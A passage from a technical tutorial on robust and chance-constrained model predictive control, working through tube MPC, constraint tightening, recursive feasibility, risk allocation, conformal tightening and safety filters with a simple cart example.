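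minimise the cost of the plan, such that for every w₀, …, w_{N−1} in the uncertainty set

- x₀ is the measured state and x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),
- every x_k and u_k is within its limits,
- x_N lies in the terminal set.

The terminal set contains states from which a simple known controller can keep the system within the set forever. It makes up for the plan stopping after N steps.

### Why a fixed action sequence is too cautious

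The simplest plan is a list of N actions. For the cart with x' = x + u + w and |w| ≤ 0.1, let z_k be the position after k steps if there were no disturbance. The real position is z_k plus all the disturbances so far, so it can be off by up to 0.1k. To keep the cart on the track, |x| ≤ 1, the plan has to satisfy

|z_k| ≤ 1 − 0.1k.

After five steps, the planned position must be within 0.5 of the middle. After ten steps, the error bound covers the whole allowed range, so the planned position must be exactly 0. No eleven-step plan exists, even though the cart can stay on the track forever.

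The calculation is too cautious because it ignores measurements the controller will make. If the cart drifts to the right, the controller will measure the drift and push back, but a fixed list of actions cannot change in response. Raković (2016), in *Robust Model Predictive Control*, compares this kind of planning to a careless man crossing a street.

The exact remedy is to plan a policy, which specifies an action for every state the system might reach. Raković considers this intractable. For a linear system with convex limits, examining only the extreme disturbances is enough, but the number of possible sequences still grows quickly with the number of steps. The cart has two extremes per step, so ten steps give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. A machine with three independent disturbance components has eight extreme combinations per step, which give more than a billion sequences over ten steps.

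### Building a tube

Tube MPC is a compromise between planning a fixed list of actions and planning a full policy. It plans one trajectory and adds a fixed rule for correcting deviations from it. The tube is the sequence of sets around the planned trajectory that should contain the actual trajectory.

The plan consists of nominal states z and nominal actions v, which follow the model without a disturbance. For the cart, z' = z + v. The real action adds a correction proportional to the error e = x − z:

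u = v + Ke.

With K = −0.5, the cart corrects half of its error at each step. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

e' = x' − z' = (x + v − 0.5e + w) − (z + v) = 0.5e + w.

The error no longer accumulates without limit. If |e| ≤ 0.2, then |e'| ≤ 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so an error that starts between −0.2 and 0.2 stays there. This interval is therefore robustly invariant for the error, and it is the smallest such interval.

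Constraint tightening then reserves room for the error. Since the real position is within 0.2 of the planned one, the planner uses |z| ≤ 0.8 instead of |x| ≤ 1. The correction can be as large as 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the planned action must satisfy |v| ≤ 0.2 instead of 0.3. In several dimensions, the tightened set contains the points that stay within the limits no matter which error from the error set is added. Control engineers call this set the Pontryagin difference of the original constraint set and the error set.

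Suppose the cart starts at 0.5 and plans to move to 0.8, and the disturbance takes its worst value, +0.1, at every step.

| Step | Planned position | Real position with correction | Real position with the planned actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.975 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.9875 | 1.2 |

With the correction, the cart moves slowly towards the end of the track but never passes it, whereas it leaves the track at the third step without the correction.

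The designer chooses K. For this cart, K = −1 would be better because it cancels the whole error at each step, which halves the tube to 0.1 without using more of the action range. The choice is harder when the cart has momentum. Suppose its position changes by its speed at each step, its motor changes the speed, and a disturbance of up to 0.1 affects both position and speed. Gains of −1 on the position error and −2 on the speed error keep the position within 0.3 of the plan, but the corrections can take up 0.5 of the action range. Gains of −0.4 and −1.2 need only about 0.25, but the position error can reach about 0.55.

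A single fixed K is itself a restriction. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (2021) uses one for simplicity, while acknowledging that specialists in robust control may find it limiting. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) uses the same form of correction to certify a learned agent's actions.

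### The terminal set and recursive feasibility

A plan can satisfy every limit for N steps and still leave the controller with no valid plan a few steps later, for example if it ends with the car drifting too fast towards the edge of its lane.

The terminal set rules out these endings. The planned trajectory must finish in this set, where a known terminal controller satisfies the tightened limits and keeps the system in the set. For the cart, the terminal set can be the whole range |z| ≤ 0.8, with a terminal controller that plans no move (v = 0). For systems with momentum, a common choice is a state of rest or a small region around one. *Adaptive Economic Model Predictive Control* (2024), for example, requires the planned trajectory to end at a steady state.

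With this ingredient, the problem is recursively feasible, which means if it has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The following proof is for the version of tube MPC in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005), where the planner may choose the starting point z₀ of the nominal trajectory. For the cart, z₀ can be anywhere within 0.2 of the measured position, so even a cart at x = 1 has a valid plan starting at z₀ = 0.8.

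Suppose the planner has found states z₀, …, z_N and actions v₀, …, v_{N−1} that satisfy all the conditions.

1. The controller applies u = v₀ − 0.5(x − z₀), and the cart moves to x'. Its distance from the next planned state is |x' − z₁| = |0.5(x − z₀) + w| ≤ 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. **The proof uses the disturbance bound here**, in replacing |w| by 0.1.
2. Because x' is within 0.2 of z₁, the next plan may start at z₁.
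3. Shift the old plan by one step, keeping z₁, …, z_N and v₁, …, v_{N−1}. They met the tightened limits before, and the limits have not changed.
4. Append the terminal controller's action, v_N = 0. It leads to z_{N+1} = z_N, which is in the terminal set.
5. The shifted and extended plan satisfies every condition, so the new problem has at least one solution. The same argument applies at the next step, and so on without end.

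The real cart also stays within its own limits at every step, because |x| ≤ 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and |u| ≤ 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. This relies on the error staying within 0.2, which again depends on the disturbance bound. A single disturbance of 0.15 could push the error to 0.25, and the shifted plan would then no longer have a permitted starting point.

Step 3 also requires the limits to stay the same. Benders, Ferranti and Köhler (2025) point out in *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* that moving obstacles can break recursive feasibility, because the old plan may cross space that is now occupied. The designer then has to make assumptions about the obstacles, such as that they stay within known sets over time, which tends to make the robot's plans conservative.

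### Planning from the measured state

A variant called constraint-tightening MPC starts every plan at the measured state, so the error starts at zero and the tube widens along the plan. For the cart, the tube's half-width s_k follows s_{k+1} = 0.5s_k + 0.1, which gives 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2. The planned position must stay within 0.9 after one step, 0.85 after two and 0.825 after three. These limits are looser than the constant limit of 0.8, especially early in the plan.

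The proof needs one more argument, because the new plan starts at x' and not at the old z₁. The two differ by at most 0.1, again by the disturbance bound. If the new plan includes the correction that pulls it back towards the old one, the difference halves at each step and is at most 0.1 × 0.5^k after k steps. The new plan needs a margin of s_k at that point, and the old plan already had a margin of s_{k+1} at the same moment. Since

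s_{k+1} = s_k + 0.1 × 0.5^k,

the old margin is exactly large enough to cover both the difference and the new margin.

*Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies this kind of tube to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, a robot that has to balance. The error sets are ellipsoids that form a funnel along the plan. The designer computes the correction gain and the ellipsoids' shape in advance by solving an optimisation problem called a semidefinite program.

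### Nonlinear systems

For a nonlinear system, subtracting the nominal equation from the real one does not leave an equation in the error alone. The same error can shrink quickly in one part of the state space and slowly in another. Benders and colleagues therefore look for a correction and a measure of distance for which any two undisturbed trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least ρ. If disturbances can increase this distance at a rate of at most w̄, the tube size s obeys

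ds/dt = −ρs + w̄,

and starting from zero it grows as

s(t) = (1 − e^{−ρt}) w̄/ρ.

The tube's size never exceeds w̄/ρ. For example, with ρ = 2 per second and w̄ = 0.1 metres per second, the tube reaches 0.032 metres after half a second and approaches 0.05 metres. Each limit has a constant that converts this size into a margin. If the constant for a speed limit is 3 per second, the planner keeps the planned speed below the limit by a margin that approaches 0.15 metres per second.

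The terminal set must also leave room for the tube. Benders and colleagues require the distance between the planned final state and a reference trajectory, plus the tube size at that time, to be at most a number α, and prove that α must be at least w̄/ρ. A terminal set containing only the reference state would suffice without disturbances, but the first disturbance can make it unreachable. A larger α makes it easier to find a plan but requires the reference trajectory to stay further from obstacles.

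The correction and the distance measure are hard to find, and they don't exist for every system. The designer also needs the bound w̄. Benders and colleagues take the smallest and largest recorded values of each disturbance component, add the midpoint to the model as a constant bias, and use the remaining range as the uncertainty set. If the cart's recorded disturbances run from −0.04 to 0.12, the model gains a bias of 0.04 and the bound becomes 0.08. But a new disturbance can still fall outside the recorded range. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the chance of this is 2% if the new disturbance and 99 recorded ones are exchangeable.

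### Letting the planner choose the size of the tube

In the methods so far, the designer computes the tube sizes in advance, which wastes room when the error depends on the state or action. The cart's bound of 0.1 consists of 0.07 for slip and up to 0.03 for the 10% error in each move, and most of the 0.03 disappears when the cart holds still.

To exploit this, let a_k be the half-width of the tube at step k, and let the planner choose it along with the actions. The real action is at most |v_k| + 0.5a_k, and 10% of this adds to the error. The next half-width must satisfy

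a_{k+1} ≥ 0.5a_k + 0.1(|v_k| + 0.5a_k) + 0.07.

The half-width settles at 0.2, as before, if the plan keeps moving by 0.2 per step, but at 0.07/0.45, or about 0.156, if the plan stops moving. The plan can therefore stop at 0.844 instead of 0.8, provided it slows down early enough for the tube to shrink.

A tube like this is homothetic: its cross-sections all have the same shape and differ only in position and size. Raković contrasts it with the rigid tube, whose size is constant, and with later elastic tubes, whose shape can also change. In several dimensions, the designer picks a base shape, such as a box, and the planner chooses a centre and a scaling factor for each step. The planner must check that every corner of each cross-section leads into the next cross-section for every model and disturbance in the uncertainty set.

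Schoellig and colleagues describe tubes made of ellipsoids for a model learned with a Gaussian process. The planner maps the ellipsoid of possible current states through the model, adds an ellipsoid for the model error, and encloses the result in another ellipsoid. The constraints then hold with the same confidence as the Gaussian-process band under the same assumptions.

### Learning a smaller uncertainty set

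More data can shrink only the part of a tube that comes from uncertainty about the model. In the regression example, 100 recorded moves of 0.3 metres reduced the cart's total disturbance bound from 0.1 to 0.077. With K = −0.5, the tube's half-width is twice the bound, so it falls from 0.2 to 0.154. Unlimited data would bring it to 0.14, because the cart can still slip by up to 0.07 even if the engineer knows the model perfectly.

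Learning while the controller runs complicates the feasibility proof, because an updated set of possible models may include some that the previous set excluded, and the existing plan may fail for those. The usual solution is to intersect each new set with the previous one. The set then cannot grow, so a plan that was valid for the previous set remains valid for the new one.

Most such methods start from a set of models that the designer assumes to contain the true one. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) compute this set from data for a linear system x' = Ax + Bu + w with unknown A and B. The controller first collects data under a bounded exploratory policy and estimates both matrices by a form of least squares that penalises large values. A formula then gives the radius of a region around the estimate that contains the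 true matrices with high probability. The radius is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. The method encloses this region in a box, intersects it with the previous box, and plans a homothetic tube that is valid for every model in the intersection.

The guarantee is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning problem stays feasible and the system respects its limits at all steps after deployment. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

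- The disturbance has a known bound. Its values are independent, have the same distribution and average zero, and vary by at least a known minimum amount in each component.
- The initial data are bounded and numerous enough for the error formula to apply.
- One correction gain K stabilises every model in the initial set, and a suitable terminal set exists for all of them.
- The first planning problem has a solution.

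The method therefore doesn't assume a known initial set of models, but it still needs a disturbance bound. Its formula for the radius also contains the size of the true matrices, which the designer doesn't know and has to replace with an upper bound. That upper bound is still prior knowledge, though a much weaker requirement than a ready-made set of models.

The controller also adds a small random signal to every action to keep the data informative for learning, which requires a wider tube. On the cart, random moves of up to 0.02 would widen the tube by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, about as much as 100 moves of data had narrowed it.

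Lei and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on an unstable system with two state variables, using 200 initial samples, noise of up to 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps. Without control, deviations eventually grow by about 44% per step. The second state variable had to stay between −0.4 and 3. With a fixed action sequence, noise alone could shift this variable by about 2.4 in either direction within six steps. That is more than half the width of the allowed range, so no fixed ten-step plan could guarantee the limits. With feedback, the controller found a plan, the actual trajectory stayed inside the predicted tube, and the system met all its limits. The test shows that the optimisation problem can be solved for a small unstable system. It used only one starting state and did not compare the method with other controllers, so it can't confirm the stated probability or show how much the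 caution reduces performance.

### Conservatism, computation and missing solutions

A larger disturbance bound forces the cart to move more slowly. If |w| ≤ W and K = −0.5, the cart's planned position must stay within 1 − 2W and its planned move within 0.3 − W. With W = 0.1, a planned trip from −0.5 to 0.5 can take five steps. With W = 0.25, the largest planned move is 0.05, and the same trip takes twenty steps. Above W = 0.3, no plan satisfies these limits.

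That last limit comes from the motor and applies to any controller, but a tube can also fail when a solution exists. With the weaker correction K = −0.25, the tube has a half-width of 4W and fills the whole track at W = 0.25. The designer would see an infeasible problem and might blame the uncertainty set, even though a stronger correction would make the problem feasible. Falugi and Mayne's robustness guarantee for systems with unmodelled dynamics likewise holds only if the planning problem is feasible.

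The tube also covers events that may be very rare. The cart's error approaches 0.2 only after several nearly maximal disturbances in the same direction. If slip is independent from step to step, this will rarely happen, and a planner that allows a small probability of violation can use smaller margins. For learned models, Schoellig and colleagues consider worst-case regions often hard to obtain, or too conservative in practice.

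Computation is a smaller obstacle for linear systems with a rigid tube. The designer computes the error set once, offline, and Raković and Mayne (2005) describe the remaining online problem as a standard quadratic program only marginally more complex than in ordinary MPC. The offline computation is harder because exact invariant sets are practical to compute only in relatively low dimensions, which is one reason to use ellipsoids. Homothetic tubes require more online computation. For a six-dimensional box, the planner has to check 64 corners against 12 faces at each step, or 7,680 conditions over ten steps.

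Ordinary MPC is the simplest alternative. It replans from the measured state, so it corrects many disturbances without a tube. Benders and colleagues report that such a controller worked on a real robot because its designers had tuned the distance to obstacles well enough. That distance served as constraint tightening, but it wasn't derived from a disturbance bound. If the distance is too small and a disturbance pushes the robot over a limit, the planning problem becomes infeasible, and the theory provides no substitute plan. With a tube, the shifted plan remains available as long as the disturbance bound holds.

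## Chance-constrained model predictive control with an allowed risk

Chance-constrained MPC, also known as stochastic MPC, accepts a small probability of constraint violation, so it can reserve less room than the robust tube's 0.2 metres at each end of the cart's track. The planner still tightens the limits and corrects deviations by feedback, but it requires some information about the probability distribution of the disturbance instead of a worst-case bound. The designer also has to choose ε, the acceptable risk.

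### What the risk refers to

An individual chance constraint covers one limit at one time. For the right-hand end of the track at step k, it is

P(x_k ≤ 1) ≥ 1 − ε.

A joint chance constraint requires several limits to hold together, such as both ends of the track at every step of a ten-step plan:

P(|x_k| ≤ 1 for k = 1, …, 10) ≥ 1 − ε.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) observes that joint constraints can express more, while individual ones are easier to compute with.

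The stated risk can also apply to one planned horizon, rather than to a single step or a whole run. A risk of 5% for a ten-step plan is stricter than 5% for each step, but it does not limit the risk over a deployment, because the controller replans at every step. A run of 1,000 steps contains 100 ten-step stretches, and if each independently had a 5% risk of a violation, the cart's chance of finishing without one would be only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, argue that the probability for the whole mission is more meaningful, though they concede that a limit per step is easier to handle.

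### From a probability to a margin

With z_k as the planned position and e_k as the error, as before, the individual constraint says that the error may exceed 1 − z_k with a probability of at most ε. If the error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ_k, it exceeds qσ_k with a probability of exactly ε, where q is the 1 − ε quantile of the standard normal distribution. The constraint is therefore equivalent to

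z_k + qσ_k ≤ 1.

The planner can treat this as an ordinary tightened limit. In several dimensions, a limit aᵀx ≤ b works the same way, with standard deviation √(aᵀΣa), where Σ is the predicted state's covariance matrix.

Suppose the cart's disturbance is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05 and independent from step to step. With the same feedback as before, K = −0.5, the error follows e' = 0.5e + w. Variances of independent terms add, so

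σ²_{k+1} = 0.25σ²_k + 0.05².

If the starting position is measured (σ₀ = 0), the standard deviation is 0.050 after one step, 0.056 after two and 0.057 after three, and it approaches 0.05/√0.75, or about 0.058. For a risk of 5% at the right-hand end, q is 1.645. The margin starts at 0.082 and approaches 0.095, so the planned position may go as far as 0.905, compared with 0.8 for the robust tube.

Feedback matters less here than in the worst case, because random errors partly cancel. With a fixed list of actions, the standard deviation after ten steps is 0.05√10, or 0.158, which gives a margin of 0.26. The worst-case error after the same ten steps filled the whole track.

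### Dividing the risk among the steps

To keep the risk of a whole plan to at most 5%, the planner can use the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, and divide the 5% among the steps. An equal split over ten steps allows 0.5% per step, which raises q to 2.576 and the cart's margin to 0.149.

Wang and Gros give the general rule that staying within the limits for N steps with probability S requires a probability of at least 1 − (1 − S)/N at each step. For 95% over 1,000 steps this is 99.995%, and the cart's margin becomes 0.225, which is wider than the robust margin. A quantile this extreme is also an extrapolation, because a record of 1,000 steps contains on average 0.05 errors of that size. The margin therefore depends on the shape of the normal curve, which the data hardly test at that extreme.

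Wang and Gros object that the union bound ignores the correlation between violations at different steps. The more violations cluster, the more the bound overstates the risk. If the ten errors were independent, the true risk would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or 4.9%, close to the 5% the designer allowed. If all ten always rose and fell together, the true risk would be only 0.5%. The cart is close to the independent case because its feedback halves every error at the next step. A slow machine with weak feedback is closer to the fully correlated case.

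The shares don't have to be equal. Ono and Williams proposed in 2008 to treat risk as a resource and divide it to minimise the cost function, according to *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014). If only the last three steps of the cart's plan come near the end of the track, the planner can give each of them 1.6%, for a margin of 0.124, and divide the remaining 0.2% among the other seven. Those seven then need a margin of 0.2, which doesn't restrict the cart in the middle of the track. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same inequality and requires only that the shares add up to no more than the total. Wang and Gros consider the extra optimisation computationally demanding and the result still conservative. Another approach is to find an ellipsoid that contains the state with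 the required probability and fits inside the limits, but *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) notes that this is generally more conservative than dividing the risk.

### When the distribution is not known

Engineers often know the mean and variance of the disturbance but not its shape. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* (2015) handles this case by splitting a joint constraint with the union bound and converting each part with Cantelli's inequality. The inequality says that a quantity with mean zero and standard deviation σ exceeds t with a probability of at most σ²/(σ² + t²), whatever its distribution. Setting this equal to ε gives the margin

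t = σ√((1 − ε)/ε).

For ε = 5% the factor is √19, or 4.36, compared with 1.645 for the normal distribution, and the cart's margin is 0.252.

| What the planner assumes about the disturbance | Risk allowed at each step | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5% | 0.095 |
| Gaussian | 0.5% (5% shared over ten steps) | 0.149 |
| Never larger than 0.1 (robust tube) | None, if the bound holds | 0.200 |
| Known mean and variance only | 5% | 0.252 |
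| Known mean and variance only | 0.5% (5% shared over ten steps) | 0.814 |

The chance-constrained planner needs a wider margin here than the robust one, even though it tolerates some violations, because Cantelli's inequality has to cover every error distribution with the given mean and variance. One such distribution has an error of 0.252 in 5% of cases and −0.013 in the rest. The robust tube rules it out, because with |w| ≤ 0.1 the error cannot exceed 0.2. An engineer who knows both the bound and the variance can use whichever margin is smaller.

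The Gaussian margin isn't directly comparable with the robust one either, because the two rows describe different disturbances. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 exceeds 0.1 in size on about 4.6% of steps. If the noise really is Gaussian, a margin of 0.2 still works well. It is 3.5 standard deviations of the long-run error, and the cart's error exceeds it at one end on about 0.03% of steps.

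**Sampled scenarios.** If the engineer can draw samples of the disturbance from records or a simulator, the planner doesn't need a formula for its distribution. *Scenario-based Stochastic MPC for systems with uncertain dynamics* (2022) describes the scenario approach, in which the planner draws N independent sequences of disturbances and looks for one plan that meets the limits in all of them. If the problem is convex and N is large enough, the plan satisfies the original chance constraint with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the samples. Each sample is a whole sequence, so the method handles joint constraints and correlation over time without the union bound.

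In the simplest case, the plan has one decision variable, such as the cart's margin, and the planner sets it to the largest of N sampled errors. This margin is too small for a 5% risk only if all N samples fall below the true 5% margin, which happens with probability 0.95^N, or just under 0.1% for N = 135. The sampled margin is usually larger than it needs to be, since the largest of 135 Gaussian errors is typically around 0.15, well above the necessary 0.095. A plan with more free variables can fit the particular samples more closely, so it needs more of them. With ten free variables, the standard bound requires about 450. Schildbach and colleagues note that the samples can also represent uncertain system matrices, and that the planner can recover performance by discarding some of the worst samples afterwards.

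**Distributionally robust constraints.** A controller can also require the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set. Cantelli's inequality provides a way to do this for all distributions with a given mean and variance. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) criticises sets based on moments because they need precise estimates and suit only noise whose statistics stay constant. It instead uses a Wasserstein set, which contains all distributions within a chosen distance of the recorded data. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.

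Such methods often replace the chance constraint with a limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share ε of outcomes. If this average is within the limit, the probability of violation is at most ε. For the cart's Gaussian error, the worst 5% of outcomes have an average of 0.119 metres. If the true distribution can differ from this Gaussian by up to 0.002 metres, the worst case moves the top 5% of probability outwards by 0.002/0.05 = 0.04 metres, and the margin becomes 0.159 metres. At a risk of 0.5%, the same distance would add 0.4 metres.

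These constraints need not slow the planner down much. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) reduces them to linear inequalities, and *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) computes the margins offline for a learned model. The set's radius is difficult to choose, because the guarantee assumes that the true distribution lies inside the set. Theorems provide radii that satisfy this assumption with high probability, provided the recorded data come from the distribution the machine will encounter in operation.

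### Propagating uncertainty through a learned model

For the linear cart, the variance formula is exact. A learned nonlinear model complicates it, because the predicted state at one step is a random input to the model at the next, and a nonlinear function of a Gaussian variable is generally not Gaussian. Scampicchio and colleagues review the approximations for Gaussian processes:

- Linearisation replaces the model by its slope at the mean prediction. It is the cheapest method and can overestimate or underestimate the spread.
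- Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance of the next state, which is possible for certain kernels, and then treats the state as Gaussian.
- Sigma-point propagation sends a few well-chosen points through the model and computes the mean and variance from the results.

In their illustration, the true distribution of the next state has two peaks. All three methods find its mean, but a single bell curve cannot show that the state will probably be near one of the peaks rather than between them. If one peak lies beyond a limit, a margin based on the bell curve may be too large or too small.

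Another weakness of step-by-step propagation is that it usually treats the model errors at different steps as independent. But the learned function has the same error each time the machine returns to the same place. Suppose an unknown constant slope pushes the cart by g per step, and the model gives g a standard deviation of 0.03. If the planner treats the pushes as independent, the long-run error has a standard deviation of 0.03/√0.75 = 0.035, and the margin for a 5% risk is 0.057. Because the push is actually the same at every step, the error settles at 2g, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The correct margin is 0.099, and a margin of 0.057 gives a risk of about 17% instead of 5%.

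Sampling whole functions from the Gaussian process and simulating the plan with each one preserves these correlations but takes more computation. Scampicchio and colleagues report that its guarantees hold only if the real system follows the fitted Gaussian-process distribution and the planning horizon shrinks towards a fixed end. Planning a robust tube for every function in a Gaussian-process band instead avoids probabilistic propagation. The band's confidence level applies to all steps together, so the risk from the model does not accumulate over a deployment. But the random part of the disturbance still needs a bound, and the band is often too wide to be practical.

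### Why a plan may not exist at the next step

The feasibility proof for the robust tube shifts the old plan by one step and shows that it still meets the limits, whatever the disturbance was. With chance constraints, this argument can fail even for moderate disturbances. Suppose the cart's plan uses the full allowance, so that the position planned for two steps ahead is 1 − 0.092. One step later, that position is one step ahead and must stay below 1 − 0.082. Feedback removes half of the disturbance that has just occurred, and the other half must fit within the difference of 0.010. A disturbance above 0.019, which occurs on about a third of steps, therefore invalidates the shifted plan.

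The planner can usually find another plan by pushing the cart harder, but if the noise is unbounded, a large enough disturbance leaves no plan that satisfies the constraint. From x = 1.3, for example, the motor can bring the cart's expected position back only to 1.0, so no action gives it a 95% chance of being on the track at the next step. Reaching x = 1.3 would take a disturbance of at least six standard deviations from any planned position, which is extremely unlikely for this cart. A machine with momentum or a weak motor can get into such a state much more easily.

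One remedy is to allow plans to start from a state other than the measured one. *Recursively feasible Data-driven Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with additive disturbances* (2022) describes controllers that start from the measured state x when a plan from x exists, and otherwise from the state z₁ that the previous plan predicted. The paper's own method starts from (1 − λ)x + λz₁, where the planner chooses λ between 0 and 1, so it solves only one optimization problem. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) always uses a predicted state for the constraints and the measured state to improve performance.

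Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that such a controller keeps planning from an assumed position after the machine has left it. They compare it to a driver who has a flat tire but still relies on the low probability of a puncture calculated before the trip. The guarantee from the start of the run still holds as a frequency over many runs, which may be what a fleet operator needs, but it gives no assurance to passengers whose car has already drifted to the edge of its lane.

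Their own controller always starts from the measured state and, if no plan exists, enlarges the limits by the smallest sufficient factor, so the planner always has a solution. At x = 1.3 the cart would need a factor of 1.082, since an expected position of 1.0 plus the margin of 0.082 must fit inside the enlarged limit. Under conditions on the noise and the cost function, they prove that the expected factor returns to 1 over time. While the factor exceeds 1, the guaranteed probability applies to the enlarged limits, not the real ones.

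Wang and Gros instead apply the recursion to the risk of the whole mission. At each step, they accept a new plan only if its probability of completing the mission safely is at least a fraction γ of the old plan's probability from the same state. The old plan always passes this test, so the problem always has a solution. The overall probability of success is at least the initial probability multiplied by the fractions from every step. A bad disturbance may still leave the machine with a low probability of success, but the initial probability accounts for that possibility. However, every plan has to extend to the end of the mission.

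### Conformal tightening for unknown dynamics

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, use an approximate model and calibration runs on the real robot, and need neither a noise distribution nor a way to propagate it. For each of 100 random planning problems, they compute action sequences that succeed according to the model, execute them on the real system and record the largest distance between the predicted and the real trajectory. Split conformal prediction turns these 100 distances into a radius. The planner then enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal region by that radius, and solves the tightened problem with the approximate model.

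The guarantee applies to the whole task, including reaching the goal, and holds with probability 1 − α on average over planning problems. Since the robot executes the actions without feedback, its deviation from the model's prediction can grow. A car that drives 10% slower than predicted is 1.5 units behind after a straight path of 15 units, and allowing for this error shrinks the radius of a goal region from 5 units to 3.5.

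The tests used simulated arenas of 25 by 25 units with five circular obstacles. One system was a car that moved 5% to 20% slower than its model predicted. The other was a drone with random disturbances and a neural-network model trained on data without them. On 100 new problems per setting, the actual trajectories stayed within the radius more often than the target required. For the drone, the share of plans that reached the goal safely rose from about 80% at a target of 30% to 100% at a target of 90%. Without tightening, the same planner's share was about 55%. As the target rose, the planner found a solution to fewer problems.

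Each calibration score was the worst of ten action sequences, while each test involved only one. This difference is a more likely cause of the excess coverage for the car than the larger model errors that Natraj and colleagues cite. Larger errors lead to a larger radius, but scaling all errors by the same factor would leave the coverage unchanged.

The success rates also cover only problems the planner solved, and the theorem gives a weaker guarantee for this subset. If the method fails on at most 10% of all problems and the planner solves 80% of them, up to 12.5% of the returned plans could fail. The experiments showed no sign of this.

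### Adapting the margin to measured violations

The constraint in Shi and Jones limits the share of steps on which violations occur, so the controller can measure whether it is meeting the target. Let α be the target and let v_t be 1 if the state is outside its limits at step t and 0 otherwise. The controller updates a number α_t by

α_t = α_{t−1} + η(α − v_t),

where η is a step size, and plans robustly against a conformal disturbance set with a nominal coverage of 1 − α_t, after restricting α_t to values between 0 and 1. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a violation lowers α_t by 0.095, which enlarges the set, and each step without a violation raises it by 0.005. Nineteen clean steps therefore pay for one violation.

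Adding up the updates gives

average violation rate = α + (α₀ − α_t)/(ηt).

If α_t never falls below some fixed floor, any excess of the average violation rate over α shrinks to zero as t grows. If α_t never falls below its starting value α₀, the average rate never exceeds α. To enforce the floor, whenever another violation would take α_t below it, the controller must choose an action that keeps the next state within the limits for every possible disturbance. To ensure such an action exists, the controller also stays in sets of states from which it can always return to the limits in time.

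The proof requires a known worst-case bound on the disturbance, as a robust tube does, but it doesn't require the conformal sets to have their nominal coverage or the disturbances to be independent. The controller rarely has to use the worst-case bound. In the main test, the worst-case rule was active only at the start of one of the two versions.

That test simulated a system with two state variables for 1,000 steps, with Gaussian noise cut off at three standard deviations. The table gives the cost relative to a linear controller that ignored the state limits and violated them on 49% of steps.

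| Controller | Cost at a 10% target | Cost at a 20% target | Cost at a 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, long-run bound | 2.46 | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, bound at every moment | 2.79 | 1.82 | 1.21 |
| Stochastic MPC that knows the noise distribution | 4.08 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Robust MPC | 12.46 | 12.46 | 12.46 |

At the lower targets, the adaptive controller beat a method given the exact distribution because that method enforces its constraint through a stricter sufficient condition and is therefore more cautious than the target requires. The advantage disappears at 40%, and at 0% the adaptive controller has a slightly higher cost than robust MPC. The two bounds also differ early in a run. At the 10% target, the average under the long-run bound peaked at 25% and was 10.3% after 1,000 steps, while under the stricter bound it never exceeded 9.5%. The results depend on η, which Shi and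 Jones chose by hand. If η is too small, the margins adapt slowly, and if it is too large, the controller alternates between ignoring the disturbance and guarding against the worst case.

They then repeated the test with inaccurate models, adding a random error of up to 0.1 to every entry of the system matrices. The disturbance now included model error, which grows with the state. Because the state may leave its limits, they could not bound the disturbance in advance, so they used 1.5 times the largest error in the calibration data as the bound. In all 30 trials the violation rates met their bounds, at costs similar to those with the exact model. However, Shi and Jones checked afterwards that every disturbance had stayed within the assumed bound. The trials show that the method tolerates a poor model when the worst-case bound is large enough, but not what happens when the factor of 1.5 is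 too small.

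## Safety filters that correct proposed actions

Unlike MPC, a safety filter leaves the choice of action to the agent. At each step it solves this problem:

find the permitted action closest to the proposed one, such that the next state is in the safe set for every disturbance in the uncertainty set.

The safe set has to be robustly invariant, so that the problem still has a solution at the next step. For the cart, the whole track qualifies. Suppose the cart is at x = 0.7 and the agent proposes a move of 0.3. The worst disturbance would take the cart to 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.1, past the end of the track. The filter returns 0.2 instead, because 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1. A proposal of 0.15 would pass unchanged.

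An ideal filter would minimise the change to the agent's actions over the whole run. Wabersich and colleagues point out that this would require all the agent's future proposals, which are rarely available. Practical filters therefore minimise the change to the present action, or switch to a safe controller when necessary. These filters differ mainly in how they represent the safe set.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

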